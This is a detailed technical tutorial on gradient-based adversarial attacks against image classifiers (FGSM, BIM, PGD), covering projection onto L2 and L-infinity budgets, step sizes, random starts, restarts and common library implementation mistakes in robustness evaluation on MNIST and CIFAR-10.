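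Colour photographs usually leave more room for the perturbation. If an attack spreads an L2 budget of 0.5 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, only values within two or three intensity levels of black or white reach a limit. Real gradients are uneven, and some photographs have large white backgrounds, so clipping can still remove a good deal of the perturbation from individual images.

BIM and PGD narrow the gap because they project after every step, so a later step can use budget that an earlier projection left unused. If the gradient stays at (3, −4) and each step has length 0.1, scaling first settles at about (0.05, −0.236), with a gain of 1.09, and clipping first settles at about (0.038, −0.247), with a gain of 1.10. The maximum possible gain is 1.13, and both methods approach the exact answer as the steps get smaller. A poor projection affects FGM most because it has no later steps to correct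 it.

The best direct evidence that an inexact projection weakens an attack comes from a third budget, L1, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) studied attacks that project onto the L1 ball and then clip. They prove that this shortcut never lands further from the original image in L1 distance than the exact projection, and often lands closer, so the attacks cannot reach part of the allowed set. Switching several attacks to the exact projection made them stronger in almost all cases on two CIFAR-10 models.

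The effect under L2 is probably smaller. Croce and Hein expect the pixel range to matter most under L1, where they use a budget of 12, compared with the usual 0.5 under L2. Both shortcuts stay inside the allowed set, so the error can only make robust accuracy look too high.

### What the libraries do

Most widely available code scales the perturbation before clipping to the pixel range. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, does this in its L2 version of PGD, and so does Captum, a PyTorch library mainly for interpreting models. The TensorFlow version of CleverHans, an older attack library, first clips to the pixel range in its gradient step, then scales the perturbation, and clips again only to remove rounding errors.

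Sources differ on whether APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adapts its own step size, clips or scales first. Liang and colleagues write that it clips first, but the Torchattacks port scales first and clips last, and so does *apgd eval*, a copy of the AutoAttack code on Hugging Face. That copy does have an exact projection for L1.

Two correct implementations can therefore return slightly different L2 perturbations from the same starting point, gradient and budget. Under L-infinity this source of disagreement doesn't exist.

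The defaults for the pixel range matter more than the order of projection and clipping. Torchattacks always clips to [0, 1] and requires its inputs to be on that scale. Captum and CleverHans apply no pixel limits unless the user sets them. If the user forgets, the attack can use values that no image can have, and the measured accuracy may be lower than the true robust accuracy.

Programmers also have to handle δ = 0, where the L2 factor min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂) divides by zero. Torchattacks' PGD code computes ε/‖δ‖₂ directly. Floating-point division gives infinity, the minimum with 1 is 1, and the perturbation correctly stays at zero. The APGD code instead divides δ by its length, then multiplies by the smaller of ε and that length. This would give 0/0, so the code adds 10⁻¹² to the denominator.

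### Common mistakes

Projecting around the current image instead of the original lets the attack use the full budget again at every step. If ε is 8/255 and each step moves a pixel by 2/255, the projection never has any effect, and ten steps can move a pixel by 20/255. The measured accuracy may be far too low as a result. THU-ML's *Source code for ares.utils.adv*, part of the ARES robustness library, avoids this by storing the original input when it creates the object that takes the steps. The same bug can occur even when the code projects around the original image, x. If the attack starts from x without copying it and then updates the pixels in place, x changes too, so the difference between the two is always zero.

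Taking one L2 norm over a whole batch makes the attack too weak. Suppose a batch holds 100 images, each with a perturbation of length 0.5, and ε is 0.5. Every perturbation is already within budget, but the norm of the batch is 5, so the code multiplies them all by 0.1. Robust accuracy then comes out too high and depends on the batch size. The L2-ball function in Optax, an optimisation library for JAX, treats its whole input as a single vector, so it has to be called on one image at a time or mapped over the batch. IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils* computes a separate norm for each image by taking it over every dimension except the first.

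The opposite mistake is to take the norm over too few dimensions. PyTorch usually stores a batch of CIFAR-10 images with the dimensions image, colour, height and width. A norm over the colour dimension alone gives each of the 1,024 pixel positions its own budget of ε, so the whole perturbation can reach an L2 norm of 32ε. The L-infinity clamp avoids both errors because it limits each pixel value separately.

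Clipping in normalised units causes problems under either norm. Many models expect inputs normalised by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, clamping the perturbation to ±8/255 in normalised units allows a real pixel change of only 2/255, so the attack is too weak. Clipping the normalised image to [0, 1] forces every real pixel value into the range from 0.5 to 0.75, which can badly distort the image even when δ is zero. The proofs above also fail because the original image is no longer inside the box. The simplest remedy is to run the attack on pixels in [0, 1] and normalise inside the model.

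## Repeated gradient steps: BIM and PGD

FGSM and FGM use one gradient for the whole distance ε. BIM and PGD take a shorter step of size α, project the result back into the allowed set, and compute a new gradient at the resulting point. The linear approximation only has to hold over a distance of α at a time.

### The loop under each norm

Under an L-infinity budget, T steps of BIM are:

```
x₀ = x
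for t = 0, 1, ..., T - 1:
    g    = ∇ₓL(xₜ, y)               gradient at the current point
    δ    = xₜ + α sign(g) - x       step, measured from the original
    δ    = min(ε, max(-ε, δ))       projection onto the budget
    xₜ₊₁ = min(1, max(0, x + δ))    clipping to the pixel range
```

Under an L2 budget, the step and the projection change:

```
x₀ = x
for t = 0, 1, ..., T - 1:
    g    = ∇ₓL(xₜ, y)
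    δ    = xₜ + α g/‖g‖₂ - x
    δ    = δ × min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)
    xₜ₊₁ = min(1, max(0, x + δ))
```

PGD runs the same loop but draws x₀ at random from the allowed set. In both attacks, x remains the original image, and each step updates xₜ.

Each pass is an FGSM or FGM step with a budget of α, followed by a projection. CleverHans implements PGD this way, calling its fast gradient method at every iteration with the step size as the budget. With T = 1 and α = ε, BIM is the same as FGSM or FGM.

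The targeted version changes the label and the sign as targeted FGSM does. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* uses the same step size and number of steps for both the targeted and untargeted attacks.

### BIM, PGD and other names

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* defines BIM only for L-infinity and starts it from the original image. In an early version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues call the multi-step attack FGSMᵏ and describe it as essentially projected gradient descent on the negative loss, which is why an attack that increases the loss has "descent" in its name. They cite Kurakin and colleagues for the attack, and projected gradient descent was already a standard method for constrained optimisation. In their experiments, Mądry and colleagues start the attack from a random point and also run it under L2.

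Later sources use the names BIM and PGD differently. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) treats BIM as equivalent to the L-infinity version of PGD. *Gradient-based attacks*, an older manual page for the widely used attack library Foolbox, gives "PGD without random start" as another name for BIM. Torchattacks also calls BIM iterative FGSM. The newer Foolbox documentation lists BIM and PGD as separate attacks under both norms, but each has a switch for the random start, so they differ only in their default settings.

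A reader therefore can't tell from the name alone how an attack started. The starting point can matter a great deal for an individual image. In the earlier one-pixel example with three classes, the gradient is zero at the original image, so BIM never moves, however many steps it takes. PGD avoids this problem from almost any random start. To make a result reproducible, a paper has to give the norm, ε, α, the number of steps and the starting point.

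### The gradient in the printed formula

The PGD formula printed by Mądry and colleagues has the gradient at x, while the BIM formula has it at the current point:

```
PGD, as printed:  xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(x,  y)))
BIM, as printed:  xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))
```

Here Π is the projection. Code that follows the first line literally gets the same gradient signs at every step. Starting from x, it moves each pixel in one direction to the limit where FGSM would put it with a single gradient. A random start doesn't help, because once the steps add up to 2ε, every pixel with a nonzero gradient has reached that same limit wherever it began.

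The gradient is evidently meant to be taken at the current point. *pgd_attack.py*, a public copy of the attack script from the paper's CIFAR-10 challenge, feeds the updated image back into the model before each step. Testing on a linear model won't reveal the mistake of using the gradient at the original image for every step, because a linear model's gradient has the same signs everywhere and both versions give the same answer.

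### Overshooting with one step

A one-pixel example shows what a single long step can miss. Let the pixel start at 0, so δ can be anything from 0 to 1, and suppose a two-class model has the margin

```
m(δ) = (δ - 0.45)² - 0.01
```

The margin m is the correct class's logit minus the other class's, so the model is wrong when m is negative, which happens when δ is between 0.35 and 0.55. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss rises whenever m falls, so the attacks move in the direction that lowers m. The slope of m at δ = 0 is −0.9, so the first step increases δ.

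| Budget ε | FGSM | BIM with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | δ = 0.3, m = 0.0125, correct | stops at 0.3, correct |
| 0.5 | δ = 0.5, m = −0.0075, wrong | alternates between 0.4 and 0.5, wrong |
| 1.0 | δ = 1.0, m = 0.2925, correct | alternates between 0.4 and 0.5, wrong |

At ε = 1, FGSM steps over the whole misclassified region, and the margin ends up larger than its starting value of 0.1925. BIM moves through 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and enters the region at 0.4. The slope there is still negative, so BIM continues to 0.5. The slope at 0.5 is positive, so the next step returns to 0.4.

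Measured accuracy under FGSM can therefore rise with ε, although true robust accuracy cannot, so a rising curve shows that the attack is failing at the larger budgets. High accuracy at a very large budget is just as suspicious. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier paper that tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An adversary who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which removes all the information the classifier needs.

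BIM has the same problem if its steps are too long. With α = 0.3 and ε = 1, it alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, and the model classifies both points correctly. At ε = 0.5, the projection stops the second step at 0.5, and the attack succeeds. An evaluator who tests several budgets can correct such cases by counting a success at one budget as a success at all larger budgets, because a perturbation that fits a small budget also fits every larger one.

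Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) describe iterative FGSM-type attacks without restarts as highly sensitive to the step size. Their PGD variant, WITCHcraft, uses a random step size and outperformed ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 and MNIST without extra computation.

### When a pixel has to turn back

With one pixel, BIM did better only because it stopped earlier. With more pixels, it can also correct a direction that FGSM gets wrong. Take an image with two pixels at 0.5, add changes a and b, and let the margin be

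```
m(a, b) = 0.05 - 0.2a + 0.1b - 1.5ab
```

At the original image, the slope is −0.2 in a and +0.1 in b. With ε = 0.2, FGSM therefore brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. At (0.2, −0.2) the product term cancels everything the attack has gained, and the margin is 0.05 again. BIM with α = 0.1 takes a different path:

| Step | (a, b) | Margin | Slopes in a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.050 | −0.20, +0.10 |
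| 1 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.035 | −0.05, −0.05 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0) | 0.010 | −0.20, −0.20 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.1) | −0.010 | −0.35, −0.20 |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.2) | −0.030 | −0.50, −0.20 |

After one step, the slope in b has changed sign because, with the first pixel brighter, brightening the second also helps the attack. BIM therefore starts brightening the second pixel and fools the model at the third step. Code that kept using the gradient computed at x would end at (0.2, −0.2), like FGSM.

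### Keeping the best iterate

In the one-pixel example with α = 0.1, BIM alternates between two points, and the model is wrong at both, so the attack succeeds whichever one the loop stops at. With α = 0.25, BIM alternates between 0.25, where the margin is 0.03, and 0.5, where it is −0.0075. The attack therefore succeeds after an even number of steps and fails after an odd number, even though every run of at least two steps reaches an adversarial image.

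The code should therefore keep the iterate with the highest loss. Torchattacks and *pgd_attack.py* both return the last iterate, but robustness, a Python library from Mądry's lab, returns the one with the highest loss by default.

Choosing the iterate with the highest loss is a good rule, but with more than two classes it can pass over an iterate that the model misclassifies. Suppose one iterate gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each, so the model is right with a loss of 0.92. Another gives the correct class 0.45 and the other two 0.50 and 0.05, so the model is wrong even though the loss is only 0.80. For measuring robust accuracy, any misclassified iterate should take precedence, and the loss should rank iterates only when none is misclassified.

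Keeping the best iterate adds very little computation. Computing the gradient at xₜ already requires the logits there, so only the final point needs an extra forward pass. An evaluator who only wants robust accuracy can stop attacking an image as soon as the model misclassifies one iterate.

### How far the steps can reach

Steps that are too short cause the opposite problem, because the attack may run out of steps before it has used its budget. Under L-infinity no pixel moves by more than α per step, and under L2 the whole image moves by at most α. After T steps, the attack is therefore no further than Tα from where it started. This gives a simple rule:

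```
from the original image:  T × α ≥ ε
from a random start:      T × α ≥ 2ε, roughly
```

The second line is stricter because a random start may lie on one side of the ball and the best perturbation on the other. When testing their networks at several budgets, Mądry and colleagues use 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100 so that the attack can reach the boundary from any starting point and still move along it.

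*Adversarial examples in the physical world* uses pixel values from 0 to 255, a step size of α = 1 and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, a heuristic meant to reach the edge of the ball with a manageable amount of computation. That gives 10 steps at ε = 8, 20 at ε = 16 and 36 at ε = 32. Akhtar and Mian round the number down. When ε is a whole number, this still leaves at least ε steps, enough to reach the edge.

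The table compares these settings with the defaults of two libraries. The reach is T × α as a multiple of ε.

| Setting | Steps and step size | Reach | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ε = 8 | 10 × 1 | 1.25ε | original image |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 40 × 0.01 | 1.33ε | random |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training, ε = 8 | 7 × 2 | 1.75ε | random |
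| Mądry and colleagues, strongest CIFAR-10 test, ε = 8 | 20 × 2 | 5ε | random |
| Foolbox, L2 PGD | 50 × 0.025ε | 1.25ε | random |
| Foolbox, L-infinity PGD | 40 × 0.033ε | 1.33ε | random |
| Foolbox, BIM under either norm | 10 × 0.2ε | 2ε | original image |
| Torchattacks, L-infinity PGD, ε = 8/255 | 10 × 2/255 | 2.5ε | random |
| Torchattacks, L2 PGD, ε = 1 | 10 × 0.2 | 2ε | random |

Every setting passes the first test, but several that use a random start fail the second, including Foolbox's L2 PGD. If that attack starts on the edge of the ball and has to travel straight through the centre, it gets only a quarter of the way from the centre to the far edge.

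Such a start is the worst case and very unlikely in an image with thousands of pixel values, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. Under L-infinity, if each pixel starts at a uniformly random point between −ε and ε, a reach of rε (with r up to 2) lets a fraction r/2 of the pixels get to the limit the gradient points toward. For a reach of 1.33ε, that is two thirds of the pixels. The rest move in the right direction but stop short of the limit.

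Meeting the rule does not guarantee that the attack uses its full budget, because steps can partly cancel. In the two-pixel example, two steps of 0.1 satisfy the first line for ε = 0.2, but they end at (0.2, 0), where the model still classifies the input correctly, because the second pixel moved down in one step and back up in the other. Under L2, 50 steps of 0.025ε add up to 1.25ε only if they all point the same way. If every step were perpendicular to the others, the perturbation would have a length of √50 × 0.025ε, or about 0.18ε. A reach of 2ε or more is therefore sensible even when the attack starts from the original image.

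### Sweeping the budget with a fixed step size

The rule matters most when an evaluator measures accuracy at a series of budgets. Torchattacks defaults to ten steps with α = 2/255, regardless of ε, so the attack can move a pixel by at most 20/255. That is more than enough for the default budget of 8/255. If a user raises ε to 32/255 and changes nothing else, the attack cannot reach the edge of the ball from the original image.

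BIM cannot move any pixel further than 20/255, so the projection onto the budget does nothing at any ε from 20/255 upwards. The attack returns the same images at 20/255, 24/255 and 32/255, and the accuracy curve is flat between them. PGD's results do change, because its starting points spread out as ε grows, but at 32/255 only about 31% of pixels can reach the limit that the gradient favours. Either curve could be misread as robustness to large perturbations, when the attack takes too few steps to use the full budget.

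One remedy is to make α a fraction of ε. The attack then takes the same amount of compute at every budget, but its steps get coarser as ε grows. With α = 0.2ε, a step is 1.6/255 when ε is 8/255 and 6.4/255 when ε is 32/255. Foolbox uses a relative step size by default, but a user who supplies an absolute one overrides it and brings the problem back.

The other remedy is to keep α fixed and add steps. Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.iter_fgsm_attack*, sets the number of steps to 1.25ε/α, rounded down. When α is large, rounding down can leave too few steps to use the full budget. With α = 0.7ε, for example, the formula allows one step, which covers only 70% of the budget. Rounding up avoids this.

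Torchattacks' BIM has a similar option. If the user sets the number of steps to 0, the code uses min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, with ε in units of 1/255. The formula assumes that α is 1/255, but the code doesn't check this. With α = 0.5/255 and ε = 32/255, the attack takes 36 steps and can change each pixel value by at most 18/255.

A fixed α can also be too large at the low end of a sweep. With α = 2/255 and ε = 1/255, a single step moves a pixel from one limit to the other, so each step pushes every pixel with a nonzero gradient all the way to a limit. Pushing pixels to their limits is optimal for a linear loss and often works well at such small budgets, but the attack can't move those pixels to any value in between.

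### Why the steps ignore the length of the gradient

Standard gradient ascent adds α times the gradient. The attacks instead use its sign or the normalised gradient, because the gradient's length is a poor measure of how far the image needs to move.

The FGSM formula without the sign function had the same weakness, because its step shrinks as the model becomes more confident. In the three-pixel example, a raw step would be 231 times shorter if the probability of the wrong class were 0.001 instead of 0.231. Images classified with the most confidence would therefore get the shortest steps, even though they usually need the largest change.

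Gradients in real networks vary at least as widely. AI Village's *Gradient Attacks*, a tutorial on images with 3,072 values, reports input gradients with L2 lengths from 0.000002 to 0.003. If the lengths stayed constant, raw steps with α = 1 would need about 170 iterations to cover an L2 distance of 0.5 with the largest gradient and 250,000 with the smallest, so no single α would suit both images.

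Normalising makes α a distance in pixel units, which the reach rule depends on. Mądry and colleagues similarly say that sign steps and fixed-length L2 steps make the step size easier to choose. Among steps of size α, sign steps also give the largest first-order increase in the loss under L-infinity, and normalised steps do so under L2, by the same argument that justified FGSM and FGM.

Fixed-length steps don't shrink near a peak of the loss, which is why BIM alternates in the one-pixel example. Raw steps of 0.25 times the slope would halve the distance to 0.45 each time, passing through 0.225, 0.338 and 0.394 before settling. But if the model's logits were all a thousand times smaller, its predictions would be the same, and raw steps would need about 3,000 iterations to get inside the misclassified region, while BIM would still need four. APGD addresses the problem with fixed-length steps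 by adapting its step size during the attack.

Whether to still call the result projected gradient descent is a matter of taste. In the CleverHans GitHub thread *Bug in ProjectedGradientDescent implementation?*, users debate whether normalising the gradient departs from the textbook method. One points out that under L2, choosing a different step size for each example would have the same effect. This doesn't hold under L-infinity, because taking signs can change the gradient's direction, for example from (3, −4) to (1, −1). Optimisation textbooks would call the sign step steepest ascent under the L-infinity norm.

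Very small gradients can still shrink the steps under L2. To avoid dividing by zero, Torchattacks adds 10⁻¹⁰ to the gradient's length before normalizing, so a gradient of length 10⁻¹² produces a step of only about 1% of α. L-infinity steps use only the gradient's signs, so small gradients don't shrink them, although a gradient that rounds to exactly zero stops both attacks.

### What the extra steps cost

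Almost all the computation goes into running the model forwards and backwards, so the number of gradient evaluations is a good measure of how much computation an attack needs. FGSM and FGM need one evaluation per image, while BIM and PGD need one for each of their T steps, multiplied by the number of restarts. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, FGSM takes 10,000 gradient evaluations, ten steps of BIM take 100,000, and Foolbox's default L2 PGD takes 500,000. The strongest PGD test that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST used 100 steps and 20 restarts, or 2,000 gradient evaluations per image. A sweep repeats all of an attack's evaluations at every budget.

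The steps for one image must run in sequence because each starts from the point the previous one produced. Different images and restarts can run in parallel.

The extra computation is most burdensome in adversarial training, which attacks every batch. With the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, each weight update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one. For testing they use 20 steps, which lowers the measured accuracy of their larger network from 50.0% to 45.8%, and they report that other settings made little further difference. The 20 steps can also cover a total distance of 5ε instead of 1.75ε, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of computing the gradient more times from the effect of the longer distance. Their plots show the loss rising quickly during an attack and levelling off well before the hundredth step.

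## Random starting points and restarts

BIM starts from the original image, so every run against an ordinary classifier gives the same result. PGD starts from a random point nearby, which can move it away from an unhelpful gradient at the original image. Each restart from another random point may also find an adversarial example that earlier runs missed.

### What a random start changes

In the earlier one-pixel example with three classes, BIM never moved because the gradient at the original image was zero. A gradient can also be large but misleading. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found such gradients in an Inception v3 network trained on single-step attacks. Its input gradients were larger on average than those of an ordinary Inception v3 (0.17 against 0.10), but the loss curved so sharply around each image that the gradient there poorly predicted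 the loss further away.

Their attack, R+FGSM, takes a random step before it computes the gradient. In their ImageNet tests, each step used half the budget:

```
x'    = x  + (ε/2) × (a random sign for each pixel value)
x_adv = x' + (ε/2) × sign(∇ₓL(x', y))
```

On a linear loss, R+FGSM would gain only half as much as FGSM on average, because the effects of the random signs cancel. On real networks it did better. The table gives error rates on ImageNet at ε = 16/256 for versions of the attacks that target the least likely class:

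| Attack | Gradients per image | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on single-step attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1 | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 1 | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 2 | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Starting with a random step worked better than starting with a gradient step against the adversarially trained network, but taking two gradient steps was the strongest of the three attacks against the ordinary network.

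A random start does not replace additional attack steps. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM images, and it correctly classified more than 90% of R+FGSM images but only 18.0% of the images produced by 20-step PGD.

Random starts also help in single-step adversarial training, and *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes a different reason. A pixel that starts at a random point between −ε and ε and then takes one step may stop short of the limit that FGSM would have reached. With a step of 1.25ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel is about 0.89ε instead of ε. The paper proves that a random start reduces the expected size of the perturbation, and argues that this makes the linear approximation work better. With a random start and this step size, FGSM training works up to ε = 9/255 instead of 6/255, but at 10/255 the trained network's accuracy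 under attack is zero.

With more steps, different starts can lead to different peaks of the loss. For example, an attack might perturb one pixel of value 0.5, with a budget of 0.3, against a two-class model whose margin is highest at δ = 0.1. The margin falls steadily on both sides, to 0.05 at δ = −0.3 and −0.05 at δ = 0.3, so only perturbations near δ = 0.3 fool the model. BIM starts at δ = 0, where the margin falls towards the left, so it ends at −0.3 and fails every time. PGD with small steps succeeds whenever it starts to the right of 0.1, which happens a third of the time. The probability that every run fails is about 13% for five runs and under 2% for ten.

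When fewer starting points lead to an adversarial example, finding one takes far more runs. If only 1% do, 100 runs still have a 37% chance of finding none.

### Drawing the starting point

For an image with d pixel values, the usual choice is a uniformly random point in the ball:

```
L-infinity:  δᵢ = ε(2uᵢ - 1)            a separate uᵢ for each pixel value
L2:          δ  = ε u^(1/d) × n/‖n‖₂    one u for the whole image
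```

Each u is uniform on [0, 1], and n is a vector of d independent standard normal draws. The code then clips x + δ to the pixel range. Under L-infinity, clipping leaves a black pixel at exactly 0 about half the time. Drawing each pixel value uniformly from its own allowed interval avoids this, but both methods give valid starting points.

Under L2, the normal draws determine the direction. Their joint density depends only on the length of n, so every direction is equally likely. The radius uses the d-th root because the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d. The share of the ball within r of the centre is therefore (r/ε)^d, and setting this equal to u gives r = εu^(1/d). The median radius is 0.71ε for two pixel values and 0.9998ε for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so a uniformly random point in the CIFAR-10 ball almost always lies very close to the surface.

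Voelker, Gosmann and Stewart (2017), in *Efficiently sampling vectors and coordinates from the n-sphere and n-ball*, prove that another method gives the same distribution. The code draws d + 2 normal values, divides them by their joint length, discards any two and multiplies the rest by ε. With d = 1, this takes a random point on an ordinary sphere and keeps one coordinate, which is uniform between −1 and 1. rai_toolbox, a PyTorch library from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, cites their report in its code for the uniform L2 start. secml-torch also samples uniformly from L2 and L-infinity balls (*Source code for secmlt.data.lp_uniform_sampling*).

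Torchattacks' L2 version of PGD does not sample starting points uniformly from the ε-ball, although a comment in the code describes them as uniformly random. It draws a random direction from a normal distribution, then sets the radius to εu instead of εu^(1/d), where u is uniform on [0, 1] and d is the number of input dimensions. The median radius is therefore 0.5ε for any image size. On CIFAR-10, half of the starting points fall within 0.5ε of the original image, a region that holds about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of the ball's volume.

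This probably has little effect on the attack's strength. A start at 0.5ε is usually far enough from the original image to escape a misleading gradient there, and only 1% of starts fall within 0.01ε of the image. The directions are still uniformly random, so different runs start in very different directions from the image.

Starting closer to the original image even helps when the loss is nearly linear, because the attack has less random perturbation to undo. Suppose the loss is linear, the starting direction is perpendicular to the gradient and no pixel reaches 0 or 1. With Torchattacks' default of ten steps of 0.2ε, PGD achieves 98% of the largest possible increase in loss when it starts 0.5ε from the original image, and 95% when it starts at distance ε. BIM would achieve the full increase after five steps.

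Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, deliberately start closer to the original image. The first run of FAB, their minimum-norm attack, starts at the image itself, and each restart begins at half the length of the best perturbation so far, or at 0.5ε if there is none. Starts near the surface, however, cover more of the ball and might reach peaks that inner starts miss. Anyone comparing two libraries' L2 results should expect small differences from the choice of starting point, and should turn off the random start when checking that the rest of the code agrees.

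### Combining the runs

Runs combine in the same way as different attacks: an image counts as robust only if every run fails. With four images that the model initially gets right, two runs might go like this:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | 50% |
| Second run | correct | wrong | wrong | correct | 50% |
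| Both runs combined | wrong | wrong | wrong | correct | 25% |

Averaging the two runs gives a robust accuracy of 50%, and so does reporting the more successful one. Both figures are too high because the runs break different images. The code has to record each run's result for each image and combine these records before it computes a percentage. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) do this by listing the images that survive each attack and keeping only those on every list. An evaluator can also combine several PGD runs with a BIM run that starts from the original image.

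Later runs only need to attack the images that earlier runs failed to break, because an image counts as non-robust once any run breaks it. If the first run breaks 70% of the images, each later run takes less than a third as much computation as the first. The saving is small on a robust model, where most images withstand the attack.

Adding runs can lower combined accuracy but never raise it, so each result should include the number of runs. In published tables, "20 restarts" usually means 20 runs in total, including the first.

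### How much steps and restarts added on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues reported these results in 2017 for their adversarially trained MNIST network under an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The network's clean accuracy was 98.8%.

| Attack | Runs | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
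| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Going from 40 to 100 steps takes 60 more gradients per image and lowers accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Keeping 40 steps and adding 19 runs takes 760 more gradients and lowers it by 2.8 points. Adding steps therefore lowers accuracy more per added gradient, but part of that gain may come from letting the attack move farther, because the 40-step attack can move only 1.33ε in total.

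Even with 100 steps per run, 19 more runs break another 2.5% of the images, or about 250 of the 10,000 test digits. Mądry and colleagues report no single run of 800 or 2,000 steps, so we cannot tell whether one long run would do as well as 20 shorter ones. In the margin example above it would not, because a run that starts on the wrong side of the peak stays there.

Restarts often lower accuracy much less on CIFAR-10. Addepalli and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with 100-step PGD and measured 53.92% accuracy with both one run and ten. A single run of 1,000 steps lowered it to 53.87%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, ten runs lowered accuracy from 31.28% to 31.11%.

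Adversarial training rarely needs restarts within a batch. Mądry and colleagues note that the attack draws a new starting point each time training returns to the same image, which spreads the restarts over the training run.

### The experiment with 100,000 starts

If different starts lead to different peaks, some peaks might be much higher than those PGD usually finds. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, starting from 100,000 uniformly random points in the L-infinity ball around each and continuing until the loss levelled off. They did this for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

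For each image and network, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, but the runs ended at different points. These points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to one another. The loss dipped between two end points but stayed well above its value at a random point.

Mądry and colleagues concluded that the loss has many separate peaks of similar height within the ball. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher ones, and suggested that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, but thought gradient methods would struggle to find them.

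These clustered losses are compatible with the gains from restarts on MNIST, because a small difference in loss can change the predicted label of an image that is close to being misclassified.

The experiment could easily miss rare peaks despite its many runs. If one start in a million leads to a much higher peak, 100,000 runs have about a 90% chance of missing it. All the runs also used the same loss and kind of step, so a weakness in either would affect all of them.

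Later attacks on MNIST mostly supported the conclusion for the budget used in training. In the *mnist challenge* (2017), Mądry's group invited other researchers to attack a network the group had trained in the same way. PGD with 100 steps left 92.52% accuracy, and 50 restarts lowered this to 89.62%. By August 2021, the best submission had lowered accuracy to 88.00%, only 1.62 points further. Another submission reached 88.13% using PGD with Output Diversified Initialization, which picks starting points that vary the model's outputs. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reached 88.25%.

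The broader claim about first-order attacks fared worse. Croce and Hein compared PGD with FAB, which also relies on gradients but takes them from differences between logits instead of from the loss. Each PGD run had 150 steps, so 100 runs used up to 15,000 gradients per image. The table gives the remaining accuracy on networks trained against L-infinity attacks:

| Network and budget | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 100 runs | FAB, 100 runs |
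|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity, 0.3 | 91.3% | 88.3% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| MNIST, L-infinity, 0.35 | 32.1% | 19.3% | 13.8% | 23.8% |
| MNIST, L2, 2.0 | 77.8% | 67.0% | 57.8% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 30.5% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 23.3% |

On the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, PGD beats FAB under L-infinity. Under L2, however, PGD fails to find adversarial examples for more than half of the images, even though nearly all of them have one within the budget. The original experiment covered only L-infinity, so the L2 result limits how far its conclusion extends but doesn't contradict its measurements.

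The CIFAR-10 row is harder to explain, because it uses the same norm as the original experiment and the usual budget. Robust accuracy after a hundred runs of PGD is within a percentage point of the figure after one run, yet FAB breaks another 6.3% of the images. Even if PGD finds the highest loss available, a perturbation with a lower loss can still change the predicted label.

If accuracy keeps falling as runs are added, as in the L2 row, that is a clear sign that the attack has not yet found all the adversarial examples it can. A plateau like the one on CIFAR-10 is only weak evidence that it has, and trying a different attack would help there.

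### Models with random predictions

Combining runs image by image assumes that the model always gives the same answer for the same input. Some defences add fresh random noise to each image or to the network's internal values, so repeated attempts can produce errors on their own. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the calculation. If a model classifies an image correctly with probability p each time, independently, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. With p = 0.9, an image is classified correctly on all 20 of 20 attempts only 12% of the time, even if the image is never changed.

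An attacker who can keep resubmitting an image to a randomised defence gets a new chance at an error each time, so these errors can matter in practice. Lucas and colleagues show this on CIFAR-10 with randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its accuracy fell as they allowed more attempts, while the accuracy of a version that reused the same noise stayed level. Restarts are meant to find worse perturbations, but an evaluator who only combines the runs cannot tell whether an error came from a worse perturbation or from the defence's random noise. A useful control is to classify the clean images as many times as there are runs and measure how far accuracy falls without an attack.

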